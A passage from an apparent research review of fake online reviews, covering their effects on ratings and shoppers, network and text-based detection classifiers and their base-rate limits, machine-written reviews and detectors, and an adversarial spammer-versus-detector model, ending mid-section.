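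Part of the 70% increase occurs simply because the fake reviews stop. If a product receives ten honest reviews a week, one of them with one star, and ten fakes with five stars, the one-star share is 5%. When the fakes stop, it doubles to 10% although no customer has changed their mind. Average ratings are better evidence of a real change, since products ended up with lower averages than when their sellers began recruiting reviewers. One-star reviews written after a campaign also more often mentioned products that broke or wasted the buyer's money, while earlier ones tended to mention details of the particular product. This difference was modest. A program trained to tell the two groups apart by their words was right 61% of the time in the main version, compared with about 50% for guessing.

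Gandhi and colleagues tested the prediction more directly by removing the suspected fakes. Starting from a classifier that uses the network of shared reviewers, they labelled a reviewer as fake if that reviewer had given five stars to several products that bought reviews. They then estimated each product's quality, defined as the probability that an honest reviewer has a five-star experience. Quality averaged 0.41 for products that bought reviews and 0.64 for the others.

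Their model also shows how fakes can hide this gap. If a share *θ* of a product's reviews is fake and its quality is *q*, the expected share of positive reviews is

$$\theta + (1-\theta)\,q$$

The researchers estimate that when a seller bought reviews for a product, 47% of its reviews were fake on average. With that share, a product of quality 0.41 would get 69% positive reviews, more than a product of quality 0.64 with no fake reviews. The actual displayed ratings were almost the same, at 4.34 stars for products with bought reviews and 4.31 for close competitors.

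The estimate depends on correct labels. If some of the supposed fake reviewers were honest customers who happened to like several of these products, removing their reviews would make the products look worse than they are. But a different method, based on what buyers wrote after the campaign, leads to the same conclusion. The Amazon data therefore contradict the hopeful view that fake reviews work like advertising for good products.

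The terms of the payment may explain why. Gandhi and colleagues cite work by Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020) on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace where sellers could pay for reviews through an official system. The sellers who chose to take part were high-quality ones, and the market became more efficient. Incentivized reviews normally pay the reviewer whether the review is good or bad, so a seller with a bad product gains little from them. But in the Facebook groups, the reviewer gets a refund only for a five-star review.

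In these studies, later buyers' reviews served as a kind of gold reward, but they came only after people had bought the product because of its inflated rating. A developer can check a model against a gold reward before releasing it.

### Misinformation and mistrust

Shoppers who know about fake reviews may trust all ratings less, including honest ones. To separate the effect of this mistrust from the direct effect of misinformation, Gandhi and colleagues built a model of how shoppers infer quality from ratings and choose between products. They estimated the model from weekly sales, prices and reviews, then simulated the market without fake reviews.

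The model requires an estimate of how suspicious shoppers are, so the researchers surveyed 401 people in July 2023. Respondents looked at Amazon product pages and guessed the probability that each seller had bought reviews, earning more money for better guesses. The average guess was 42% for products with bought reviews and 39% for products without them, so respondents could hardly tell them apart. They were most suspicious of high ratings, especially when a product had few reviews. In a second survey, 100 people could also read the reviews themselves. Those who read them gave an average of 35.2% for products with bought reviews and 34.8% for the others.

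*AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* finds that the AI-written summaries on Amazon's product pages give too much weight to reviews that are probably fake. Sellers who manipulated reviews got more positive summaries than other sellers with similar ratings, and their sales rank improved more than their competitors' after Amazon introduced the summaries. The study relies on proxies for which products have fake reviews, but its result held under several of them.

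In the simulations, fake reviews raise the unit sales of the sellers who buy them by 27.2% and lower honest sellers' unit sales by 4.4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which summarizes a 2025 version of the study. In the 2024 draft, fake reviews lead the median seller who buys them to charge 23 cents more and the median honest seller to charge 6 cents less.

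Most of the harm to shoppers comes from misinformation. Mistrust also leads to bad choices, but it makes a high rating less valuable, so sellers compete harder on price. The later version of *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) concludes that this competition largely offsets the harm from mistrust. The 2024 draft gives two figures for the average net loss to a shopper, 15 and 24 cents, both small next to a median price of about $24.

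In the experiment reported in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) estimated a much larger loss, about 12 cents for every dollar spent. A likely reason for the gap is that the simulated average includes the many shoppers who would have bought the same product anyway. The experiment also measured only the direct effect of fake reviews on people's choices, not how sellers respond. But price changes cannot explain most of the gap, because the simulated loss from misinformation is only about 16 cents even when prices stay fixed.

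The model also suggests why a platform might be slow to delete fake reviews. Gandhi and colleagues find that fake reviews ultimately harm Amazon. But if Amazon removes them quietly, it loses its commission on the sales they generated, while shoppers who don't know about the removals remain as suspicious as before. According to UCLA Anderson Review, this is the worst policy for the platform's short-run revenue. The most lucrative policy would be to convince the public that enforcement is strict and remove only enough fakes to make that believable. The model does not show that Amazon acts on this incentive. It also holds sellers' decisions to buy reviews fixed, so it cannot show how many would stop under stricter enforcement.

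### Fake one-star reviews that helped their targets

Attacking a rival with bad reviews on the App Store may even help the rival. In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) studied the 40,570 apps that reached the top 1,500 in China's App Store at least once between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple had filtered out roughly 10% of these apps' 58 million reviews. With the help of a large language model, the researchers classified 86% of the filtered reviews, or about 5 million, as manipulated.

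When the number of fake five-star reviews for an app doubled, its ranking improved by 11.1%, or about 82 places, within a week. The ranking also improved when fake one-star reviews doubled, by 9.2% or about 68 places.

Gu and colleagues suggest that users probably took fake praise at face value because it closely resembled genuine praise. Fake criticism was easier to recognize because its language differed more from that of genuine complaints, so users may have ignored it. The researchers also argue that every review, good or bad, increases the total and can make the app more visible. Suppose a batch of fake one-star reviews leads 20% more people to see an app and puts off 5% of those who would otherwise have installed it. Installs then rise by 14%, because 1.20 × 0.95 is 1.14. If users had believed the reviews and 30% had turned away, installs would have fallen by 16%.

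The effects were weaker for paid apps, probably because users look more carefully when they have money at stake. They were also weaker for apps other than games and for apps from larger developers. After about a month, the effect on rankings turned negative as Apple removed the fake reviews, and the distortion took up to six months to disappear.

Sabotage is also cheaper on the App Store than on Amazon, because posting a fake review of a rival's free app doesn't require buying anything. This may be why the App Store data contain enough fake negative reviews to study.

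The design is weaker than the comparison based on Amazon's purge. Rivals may attack apps that are already climbing, so the fake criticism could coincide with a better ranking without causing it. The visibility explanation is partly an inference, because the researchers measured the wording of reviews and the rankings but not what users believed. They also counted as fake only the reviews that Apple eventually filtered. If the fakes Apple missed were better written, users may have believed them, and those attacks could have harmed the apps as intended.

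## How well detection classifiers work on known cases

A competent fake looks like any other review, so researchers cannot get ground truth for a fake-review classifier just by reading reviews. They have used copied reviews, reviews they paid people to write, reviews that a platform filtered out, and products whose sellers they saw recruiting reviewers. An accuracy figure means something different for each of these sources. One word-counting method was right 89% of the time with one set of labels and 68% with another.

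### Copied reviews and reviews written to order

Jindal and Liu (2008), in *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews by 2.14 million reviewers. They read a large number of them but could not reliably pick out the deceptive ones, so they looked for copies instead. They compared two reviews by dividing the number of adjacent word pairs found in both by the number found in either, and counted the reviews as duplicates if the result was at least 90%. They ignored duplicates from the same account on the same product, since the customer might have clicked the submit button twice. They considered most other duplicates, such as the same text posted from two accounts, almost certainly fake.

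They then trained a classifier to tell duplicates from other reviews. *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) gives its AUC (area under the curve) as 0.78. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest review, so guessing gives 0.5.

The 90% rule catches only near-verbatim copies. In a 101-word review with no repeated pairs of adjacent words, replacing three scattered words changes six of the 100 pairs. The original and the copy then share 94 of the 106 distinct pairs between them, or 89%, so the spammer would be counted as an honest reviewer in the data.

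In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues doubted that duplicate reviews were representative of deceptive ones and commissioned their own fake reviews. They paid one dollar each to 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers gave each worker the name and website of a Chicago hotel and asked them to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, positive fake review.

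The researchers took the honest half of the data from five-star Tripadvisor reviews of the same 20 hotels. They chose the hotels with the most reviews, reasoning that popular hotels gain least from fakes. They also dropped 1,607 reviews by first-time authors because they thought these authors were more likely to be spammers. Dropping these reviews probably made the honest labels more reliable, but it also made the test easier, because a real filter has to classify reviews by first-time authors too. Such reviews made up 43% of the otherwise suitable five-star reviews.

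Three students judged whether 160 of the reviews were fake. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the first did reliably better than chance. They tended to take reviews as genuine. One called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, although half were.

A classifier that used single words and pairs of adjacent words correctly classified 89.6% of reviews of hotels it had not seen in training. Adding counts of psychologically meaningful word groups, such as emotion words, raised accuracy to 89.8%. Accuracy was 76.8% with those word groups alone and 73.0% with only the frequencies of parts of speech.

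The task was probably so easy for a program because honest and fake reviewers wrote about different things. People who had stayed at the hotel described the rooms, so "bathroom", "small", "floor" and "location" pointed to an honest review. People who had only seen its website wrote about themselves and the trip, so "luxury", "vacation" and "my husband" pointed to a fake. This clue would be much weaker on Amazon, where recruited reviewers have the product.

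The data also confound deception with the site each review came from. Every fake came from Mechanical Turk and every honest review from Tripadvisor, so a program that recognized only the style of each site's users would score 100% without detecting deception. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam* included no honest reviews by Mechanical Turk workers, which could have shown whether a classifier was detecting deception or only the site. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) examines this problem and the effect of owning the product. But it takes its honest reviews from verified purchases on Amazon and acknowledges that some could be fake, for example because sellers can send parcels to random addresses to generate purchases.

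### Labels from Yelp's filter

Mukherjee and colleagues tried the same text method on reviews from a real platform. Yelp lets the public see the reviews it filters out, so the researchers could label those as fake and the rest as honest. Their data covered 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in Chicago, and Yelp had filtered about 14% of the reviews.

The researchers first repeated the experiment on the commissioned fakes and got 88.8% accuracy, close to the original result. They then matched its conditions on Yelp as closely as they could, using popular Chicago hotels, reviews of four or five stars, and equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews. Accuracy fell to 67.6%. Using features of the reviewers' behaviour instead of the text, they predicted Yelp's filtering decisions with 86% accuracy.

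One possible explanation is that people who write fake reviews for a living are better at it. Mukherjee and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in fake and honest reviews, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that is zero when both groups use every word equally often. The divergence was 0.274 for the commissioned data but only 0.125 for the Yelp hotels. The filtered Yelp reviews still overused a fairly small set of words, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of the effort to sound convincing.

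The other explanation is that Yelp's labels are often wrong. If the filter had mislabelled 27% of each group at random, a text classifier that correctly classified 88.8% of reviews would agree with the labels only 68% of the time. Errors of this size could therefore account for the entire drop.

It is still possible that 27% of the labels are wrong, even though a classifier using behaviour matched 86% of them. A perfect detector of fakes would then match only 73%, but a classifier could match more by reproducing the filter's mistakes, if they aren't random. For example, if Yelp filtered everyone who had written fewer than five reviews, a program that counted each person's reviews would match its decisions perfectly, even if half of those people were honest. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that Yelp probably does use behavioural clues. The 86% therefore shows that behaviour predicts what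 Yelp filters, but it may overstate how well behaviour identifies fakes.

A classifier trained on a filter's decisions also learns to treat the fakes that the filter missed as honest, because they are labelled that way. Evidence from other sites can help. *Think Outside the Dataset* presents OneReview, which compares a business's reviews on one site with those on independent sites. A sudden improvement on only one site would be suspicious even if that site's filter had not reacted.

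### Products that share reviewers

In *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) took roughly 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers they had seen recruiting reviewers on Facebook, and compared them with 2,714 products that appeared in the same searches. The labels therefore didn't come from a laboratory or a filter. They are very reliable for the first group but less so for the second, because some of those sellers may have bought reviews where the researchers weren't looking.

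The labels apply to products, not individual reviews, because a product with bought reviews also gets honest ones. The classifier is therefore meant to identify products whose sellers buy reviews, called "buyers" below.

The classifier's most useful clues come from a graph in which each product is a point and a line joins any two products that share at least one reviewer. Suppose Ana has reviewed a kettle, a lamp and a phone case, and Ben has reviewed the same kettle and a dog bed. Ana's reviews join the kettle, the lamp and the phone case to one another, and Ben's join the kettle to the dog bed, so the kettle has three neighbours.

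The clustering coefficient measures how many of a product's neighbours are also joined to each other. The working-paper version, *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022), gives a formula that amounts to

$$c = \frac{2e}{k(k-1)}$$

where *k* is the number of neighbours and *e* is the number of lines between them. The kettle's three neighbours form three possible pairs, and only the lamp and the phone case are joined, so *c* is 1/3. If a third customer, Cara, reviews the lamp, the phone case and the dog bed, all three pairs are joined and *c* rises to 1.

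Ordinary products draw their reviewers from millions of customers, so two products that each share a reviewer with a third often have no reviewer in common. Sellers who recruit reviewers on Facebook draw on the same limited group of people, so their products share reviewers with one another.

One enthusiastic shopper can produce a high coefficient. If Ben and Cara had reviewed nothing, the kettle's only neighbours would be the lamp and the phone case, which Ana links, and *c* would again be 1. The researchers therefore also used eigenvector centrality, which is high when a product's neighbours have many well-connected neighbours. This makes it high for products in a large, dense cluster and low for a few products linked by one shopper.

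Shared reviewers were already a known clue. *Review Trade*, for example, uses a graph of reviewers who review the same products to find incentivized review groups on Amazon. To this, He and colleagues added a comparison with other kinds of evidence, on products whose sellers they had seen recruiting reviewers.

They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the products and tested them on the other 20%. In the results below, the true-positive rate is the share of products whose sellers bought fake reviews that the classifier flagged, and the true-negative rate is the share of other products that it did not flag.

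| Features | AUC | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network (four measures) | 0.890 | 0.797 | 0.839 | 0.821 |
| Clustering coefficient and eigenvector centrality only | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.812 |
| Metadata, such as ratings and timing | 0.874 | 0.748 | 0.858 | 0.811 |
| Text (1,000 word features) | 0.857 | 0.559 | 0.929 | 0.770 |
| Images | 0.592 | 0.343 | 0.792 | 0.599 |
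| All features | 0.932 | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.860 |

Two network measures did better than a thousand word features on AUC and accuracy. The text classifier missed 44% of the buyers, but part of its shortfall against the network features comes from its cut-off. It flagged fewer products of both kinds and had the best true-negative rate in the table. A lower cut-off would have caught more buyers but wrongly flagged more of the other products. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, and by that measure text was only 0.033 behind the network features.

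The lead over metadata is even smaller. A fifth of the sample is about 840 products, so the one-point difference in accuracy is roughly eight products. Combining all the features helped more than choosing one of these two sets over the other.

The classifier was right about 86% of the products. UCLA Anderson Review's *To Spot Fake Online Reviews, Target the Reviewers* describes it as 93% accurate, but 0.93 is its area under the ROC curve (AUC).

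### Why sellers cannot easily avoid sharing reviewers

The stronger argument for network features is that they are harder to fake. A seller can ask for longer reviews, photos or a ten-day wait, and recruited reviewers can avoid any phrase that seems to trigger the filter. But a seller has little control over what else a reviewer reviews. In the Nautilus interview *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews*, one of the researchers explained that sellers necessarily buy reviews from a relatively small number of people.

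The Facebook groups had at most about 370,000 members in total, while 6.1 million people had reviewed products in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category alone.

Sellers would need many more recruits to avoid the links. Suppose 1,500 sellers want 20 reviews each. If each recruit reviews ten products, 3,000 recruits are enough. If no two products can share a recruit, the sellers need 30,000, and each recruit can earn only one refund. Sellers would also have to coordinate, because choosing a reviewer who hasn't worked for other sellers doesn't help if that person accepts nine other offers the next week.

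New accounts don't help sellers avoid detection either, because platforms tend to distrust reviewers without a history. The Facebook sellers wanted people who had already reviewed other products. A recruit who built that history by accepting earlier offers has the links that the classifier looks for. Recruits could hide these links among reviews of things they bought for themselves, but none of the tests in this section measured how well this kind of evasion works.

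### From a balanced sample to a whole marketplace

Buyers made up about 36% of the products that He and colleagues collected. On most platforms the share is probably much lower, and this changes what a flag means. Precision is the share of flagged products that really are buyers. If *p* is the share of buyers among all products, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times p}{\text{TPR} \times p + (1-\text{TNR})(1-p)}$$

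where TPR and TNR are the true-positive and true-negative rates. With all features and *p* at 36%, precision is about 79%. (The accuracy figures imply that buyers were nearer 43% of the products in the test itself, which would make it 84%.)

If 5% of products are buyers, a set of 10,000 products contains 500 buyers, and the classifier flags 416 of them. It also flags 11.9% of the other 9,500, or about 1,130. Only 27% of the flagged products are then buyers, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

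At a base rate of 5%, the platform would have to cut the share of honest products it flags from 11.9% to 1.1% to reach 80% precision while still catching 83% of buyers. The ranking of the methods can also change with the base rate. At 5%, the text classifier's precision is 29% and the network classifier's is 21%, because the text classifier wrongly flagged fewer products at the cut-offs used.

Mukherjee and colleagues saw this effect in their Yelp data. They reported F1, an average of precision and the true-positive rate that is low if either is low. For hotels, the text method had an F1 of about 69 out of 100 when half the reviews were filtered ones, but only 32 when filtered reviews made up their actual share of 14%. The lower base rate alone is enough to explain nearly all of this drop.

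Low precision matters most when the penalty is severe. He and colleagues advise against automatically banning the sellers of flagged products, partly because sellers could then buy fake reviews for a rival to get it banned. A low-precision flag can still be useful for deciding which products a human should check first.

The base rate may be much lower when a developer searches a policy's answers for exploits. If one answer in a thousand contains an exploit, a detector with the same error rates would be right about fewer than 1% of the answers it flags.

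All these calculations assume that the error rates stay the same outside the test sample. They may not, because the comparison products were close competitors from the same searches and were more established than most products. In overlapping data from Gandhi and colleagues, the median close competitor had 274 reviews and the median buyer had 77, so a low review count was a sign of a buyer. But the median across all products in the search results was 51, so a classifier that relied on review counts would flag many ordinary products.

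The researchers' second test suggests that the error rates did change, though in the opposite direction. It used the Home & Kitchen category, which had about 65,000 products and 11 million reviews but no labels showing who bought reviews. The *k*-means algorithm sorted the products into 20 groups with similar metadata and network features. The classifier trained on the Facebook data then estimated how many buyers each group contained. Two groups with 3.4% of the products held about 70% of the suspected buyers, and in one of them the classifier flagged 83% of the products.

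The classifier flagged about 1,340 products, or 2%. At the earlier false positive rate of 11.9%, it would have flagged more than 7,700 even if nobody in the category had bought reviews. Its false positive rate must therefore have been far lower among ordinary products than among close competitors. It may also have missed more of the products with bought reviews, but this can't be checked without labels. The 27% in the example above shows why base rates matter, but it doesn't predict how the method would perform across Amazon.

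The second test shows that dense groups of products exist in a whole category and that a platform could find them without labels. It is weaker evidence that sellers bought fake reviews for those products. The classifier relies heavily on the same network features that the algorithm used to form the groups, so some agreement between the two was inevitable.

The working paper's version of this test also shows why the clustering coefficient needs to be combined with other measures. The group with the highest average coefficient had the lowest eigenvector centrality and was not one of the two groups that contained most of the suspected buyers.

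### Estimating how many reviews are fake

Gandhi and colleagues used this network classifier to identify the fake reviewers in their study. They applied it to 25,840 products and labelled 27,045 of 368,386 reviewers, about 7%, as fake. Those reviewers wrote almost half of the sampled five-star reviews of products whose sellers were known to buy fake reviews, but only 0.6% of the reviews of honest sellers' products. This difference supports the labels, although the classifier can mislabel honest customers as fake reviewers when it wrongly flags the products they reviewed.

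Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, estimate how common recruited reviews are on Amazon. Their method uses only public data, so regulators and journalists could run it without the platform's help. It found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers the researchers had observed independently. Of the 100 review bursts it ranked most suspicious, 87 were for products the researchers had also seen in Facebook recruitment campaigns. The other 13 may be errors, or their sellers may have recruited elsewhere.

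In a collection of Amazon reviews from 2023, the method places about one in eight verified five-star reviews in what Overgoor and colleagues call "high-evidence coordinated-recruitment structures". Treating this as the share of fake reviews requires further assumptions.

The most important one is that honest reviews rarely fall inside these structures. The 92.2% does not help here, because it measures only how many recruited reviewers the method catches. Let *s* be the share of reviews inside the structures, *t* the share of recruited reviews that the method catches, and *f* the share of honest reviews that it catches by mistake. The true share of recruited reviews is then

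$$p = \frac{s-f}{t-f}$$

The method flags 12.5% of verified five-star reviews (*s*), and 92.2% serves as a rough guide to the share of recruits' reviews it catches (*t*). If it never flags an honest review, these figures imply that 13.6% of verified five-star reviews come from recruits. If it flags 5% of honest reviews, the estimate falls to 8.6%, and if it flags 10%, to 3.0%. Because the large majority of reviews are honest, a modest error rate among them could account for most of the estimate.

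The top 100 bursts are the clearest cases, and precision normally falls further down a ranking, so their success rate doesn't show how accurate detection is overall. A suspicious burst can also include reviews from honest customers who bought the product because its rating had just improved.

The estimate could also be too low. The method worked on reviewers from Facebook groups, but it may miss recruits who work through other channels and leave different patterns. Amazon had probably deleted some recruited reviews before anyone collected the data.

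The share rises to nearly one in five of all five-star reviews when unverified reviews are included. This is surprising, because reviewers recruited on Facebook normally get the verified badge. Some of the unverified reviews may come from other kinds of campaign. Others could come from legitimate groups of frequent reviewers, such as members of Vine, Amazon's programme for giving products to selected reviewers. The products these groups review would also have many reviewers in common.

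To measure *f* directly, researchers would need a large set of reviewers they know are honest. Watching the Facebook groups can prove that a reviewer accepted an offer, but not that a reviewer never accepted one.

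## Experiments with machine-written reviews and adaptive attackers

In an experiment, researchers can create the fake reviews themselves, so they know which ones are fake. They can also change one thing at a time, such as who writes the reviews or how an attacker responds to a filter. The drawback is that the attacker tries only what the researchers thought of.

### Restaurant reviews from a 2017 neural network

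In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017), Yao, Viswanath and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, an early kind of language model, on 617,000 five-star Yelp restaurant reviews. The network generated text one character at a time, and a second program then adapted the food words to each restaurant.

The researchers tested these reviews on a classifier that used 77 language features and was trained on reviews Yelp had filtered out. When the generated text was at its most varied, the classifier flagged 58% of the machine-written reviews, but only 18% of its flags were correct. Machine-written reviews made up 12% of the test data, so it must also have flagged about 35% of the real ones. A plagiarism checker didn't help, because the network hadn't copied its training data. When set to clear 95% of real reviews, the checker cleared 96% of the machine-written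 ones.

Human readers missed most of the fakes too. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 20 reviews of a restaurant, up to five of them machine-written. They flagged 16% of the machine-written reviews in the most convincing set, and 41% of their flags were correct. These figures imply that they flagged about 3% of real reviews, so they were still roughly five times as likely to flag a machine-written review as a real one. In a second survey, readers rated the usefulness of the reviews they believed were real. The machine-written ones averaged 3.15 out of 5 and the real ones 3.28.

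The network did leave a statistical trace. Its memory had a fixed size and could not capture everything in 304 million characters of training text, so its sequences of characters differed slightly from people's. To detect this, Yao and colleagues trained one network on known machine-written reviews and another on real ones. They then compared how well each predicted a new review, character by character, and flagged the review if

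$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\log\frac{P_F(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)}{P_L(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)} > 0$$

Here *N* is the number of characters, *x* stands for the characters, and *P_F* and *P_L* are the probabilities from the networks trained on machine-written and real reviews. With 120,000 training examples of each kind, the method caught over 97% of machine-written reviews with a precision above 98%. With 1,000 of each, F1 was 0.80. It rose to 0.86 when the researchers tested only reviews of at least 300 characters, since small differences can add up more over a longer text.

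When Yao and colleagues doubled the attacker's network from 1,024 to 2,048 units, detection performance fell by 2.7% and training time rose more than fivefold. They concluded that evasion would be too expensive for all but the most resourceful attackers. That was reasonable when attackers had to train their own models, but AI companies now pay to train far better models and let anyone use them.

### Readers and chatbots at chance level

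In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had ChatGPT-o1 write another 25 in a similar style. They showed 288 British adults all 50 reviews, with information about each product, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one.

The participants were right 50.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the generated reviews fake, but also 34.2% of the real ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Readers in the 2017 study had done this much better, although the two studies used different kinds of review and different proportions of fakes. In the later study, participants became slightly more accurate as they went along, but levelled off at around 51.5%. Those who felt more confident were no more accurate.

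The more stars a review gave, the more likely participants were to call it fake, whether or not it was. The correlation between a review's star rating and participants' accuracy was −0.72 for real reviews and +0.75 for generated ones. Someone who seems good at spotting positive fakes may therefore just be rejecting positive reviews, and generated complaints are more likely to go undetected. Gu and colleagues suggested that App Store users believed fake praise and ignored fake criticism, but those users had not been told to look for fakes.

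Meng and colleagues asked seven language models to classify the same 50 reviews as real or generated, and the models scored between 36% and 50%. (The lowest figure, for Gemma-3, does not match the paper's separate results for real and generated reviews, which imply 43%.) A model can score 50% by calling every review real, as Grok-3 did. ChatGPT-o1 identified only 1.3% of the generated reviews, although it had written them. With so few reviews, a score of 38% could be due to chance, so the data do not show that any model is worse than guessing.

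On average, the models caught 9% of the generated reviews. If they had been AI judges deciding which reviews to accept, they would have wrongly accepted the other 91%. They were also more likely to classify longer reviews as real, which made them more accurate on real reviews but less accurate on generated ones. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers has a similar weakness.

Meng and colleagues used one generator and one product category, and they did not show participants reviewer histories or purchase badges. But results for other kinds of text are similar. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-written self-descriptions with 50 to 52% accuracy, and another in which training raised accuracy to only about 55%. It also cites evidence that people who use language models daily for writing can recognize AI-written non-fiction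 well. Familiarity with language models made no difference in the review experiment, perhaps because short reviews contain fewer clues.

### Trained detectors, and what they detect

Detectors trained on examples of human and AI text do far better than the seven chatbots, which were given only an instruction. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on human text from before 2020 and on matching text from four recent language models. The data included 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews. On reviews, AUC was at least 0.998 for Pangram, 0.984 for OriginalityAI and 0.960 for GPTZero.

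An older open-source detector scored only 0.56 to 0.78. It was a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to recognize the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Its outdated training data seems to be the main reason for the low scores. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (*Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, 2026) trained RoBERTa on reviews from a collection of about 78,000 generated by six newer models. It reached an F1 of 99.98% on other reviews from the same collection. It did worse on an outside benchmark of Reddit posts, news and film reviews, so a platform would probably have to keep retraining its detector as models and writing styles change. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race, and two of their three commercial detectors were already vulnerable to tools that rewrite AI text to seem more human.

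*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) calls the evidence on detecting AI-written reviews inconsistent, partly because studies use different data and labels and often rely on synthetic samples. The near-perfect scores above come from synthetic samples. They show that, under good conditions, it is possible to tell from a review's text that a machine wrote it, which neither the readers nor the chatbots could do.

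But a machine-written review can be honest, as when a customer asks a chatbot to tidy up a few notes, and a recruited Amazon reviewer can write a dishonest one without AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) examines the first problem in academic peer review. The detector Pangram caught 98.3% of fully generated peer reviews and flagged none of the fully human ones. However, detection tools could not reliably distinguish reviews that people had written and AI had polished from generated ones.

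Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reviews, of which 100 are fake. Machines wrote 50 of the fakes, and 90 of the 900 honest customers also had a machine write up their experience. A perfect detector of machine text would flag 140 reviews, of which only 50, or 36%, would be fake, and it would miss the other 50 fakes. Better detection of machine text cannot solve this, because even where the text shows whether a person or a machine wrote a review, it no longer shows whether the experience was real.

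### What fake reviews do to shoppers

Failing to recognize a fake review matters only if it changes what someone buys. In February 2020, Akesson and colleagues sent 10,000 British adults to an imitation of Amazon. Participants chose a category (headphones, dash cams or cordless vacuum cleaners), then picked one of five equally priced products, knowing that they might win it. The consumer organization Which? had tested the products. Of the five in each category, it had rated one "Best Buy", one "Don't Buy" and three in between, but the site did not show these ratings.

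The researchers divided participants at random into six groups and manipulated only the information about the worst product.

| What participants saw about the worst product | Chose the worst product | Chose the best product |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings and reviews | 10.5% | 28.3% |
| Inflated stars | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Inflated stars and fake praise | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Inflated stars and clumsy fake praise | 21.5% | 24.0% |
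| Inflated stars, fake praise and a platform endorsement | 24.7% | 24.6% |
| The same, plus a warning about fake reviews | 18.9% | 23.9% |

Inflated stars and fake praise together more than doubled the share of people who chose the worst product. Some of the stars' effect may come from position, since the site sorted products by rating and the inflated stars moved the worst one up the page.

The clumsy fakes included reviews of a face cream and reviews in which the reviewer admitted that the seller had offered them money. They worked almost as well as the more careful fakes, and the difference is within sampling error. The researchers adapted the fake texts from Amazon reviews, so the experiment did not test machine-written reviews, but the result suggests that a language model's better prose may add little to the effect on shoppers. A seller would then gain mainly from lower costs and a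 better chance of getting past a filter.

To value the bad choices, the researchers gave another 1,000 people full information about the products, including the Which? scores, and asked what they would pay. A random price then decided whether a lottery winner bought the product, so nobody could gain by misstating that amount. The average respondent valued the best headphones at £25.78 and the worst at £6.49, so a shopper whom fake reviews steer from the best pair to the worst loses about £19. Across all three categories, including people whose choice didn't change, stars and fake praise cost the average participant about £7. The estimate of 12 cents per dollar spent is based on this figure.

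The warning appeared at the top of the page and told shoppers how to spot suspicious reviews. It reduced the share who chose the worst product by 23%, and nearly all of the corresponding increase was in the share who chose middling products. Akesson and colleagues estimate that the warning recovered about 44% of the loss, or £3 per person. The standard error on their main estimate is £1.6, so the true gain could be from nothing to about £6. The share who chose the best product hardly changed, although a general warning could have made people reject honest praise for it.

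Fake reviews had less effect on people who distrusted Amazon reviews and more effect on frequent Amazon users. These comparisons are less reliable than those between the randomly assigned groups. The trial's entry in a public registry, *The impact of fake customer reviews* (Akesson, 2021), was made 20 months after the fieldwork, so it is not evidence that the researchers planned these comparisons in advance. Participants also had to choose a product and paid nothing for it, whereas a real shopper who feels unsure can leave without buying.

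### Training a spammer and a detector against each other

A platform that wants to protect shoppers should care more about the fakes that change sales than about the total number it catches. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, built this into a contest between a simulated spammer and a detector on Yelp data. They measured the spammer's success by the estimated change in a business's revenue,

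$$\text{effect} = 0.035\,\Delta r + 0.036\,\Delta e$$

where Δ*r* is the change in its average rating and Δ*e* is the change in its average rating from "elite" reviewers, here accounts with more than ten reviews. The coefficients come from Luca's research on Yelp. If the fakes that survive detection raise the overall average by half a star and the elite average by one star, the effect is 0.0535, or about 5% of baseline revenue.

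A detector can catch most fake reviews and still barely reduce their effect on revenue. Suppose a spammer posts 80 fakes from new accounts and 20 from elite ones. A detector that finds only the 80 has caught 80% of the fakes but missed the most influential ones. In tests on real Yelp data with simulated attacks, increasing the share of fakes caught from zero to 80% reduced the revenue effect only slightly for four of the five detectors.

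No single detector was safe against a spammer who knew which one the platform used. Fraudar, which looks for dense groups of accounts and businesses, reduced the total effect of one attack on Chicago businesses to 1.4, compared with about 4.9 under the other detectors. Against two other attacks it achieved almost nothing. Dou and colleagues therefore combined the five detectors and let both sides adjust their strategies:

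$$\min_q \max_p \sum_v \max\{0,\ \text{effect}_v(p,q)\}$$

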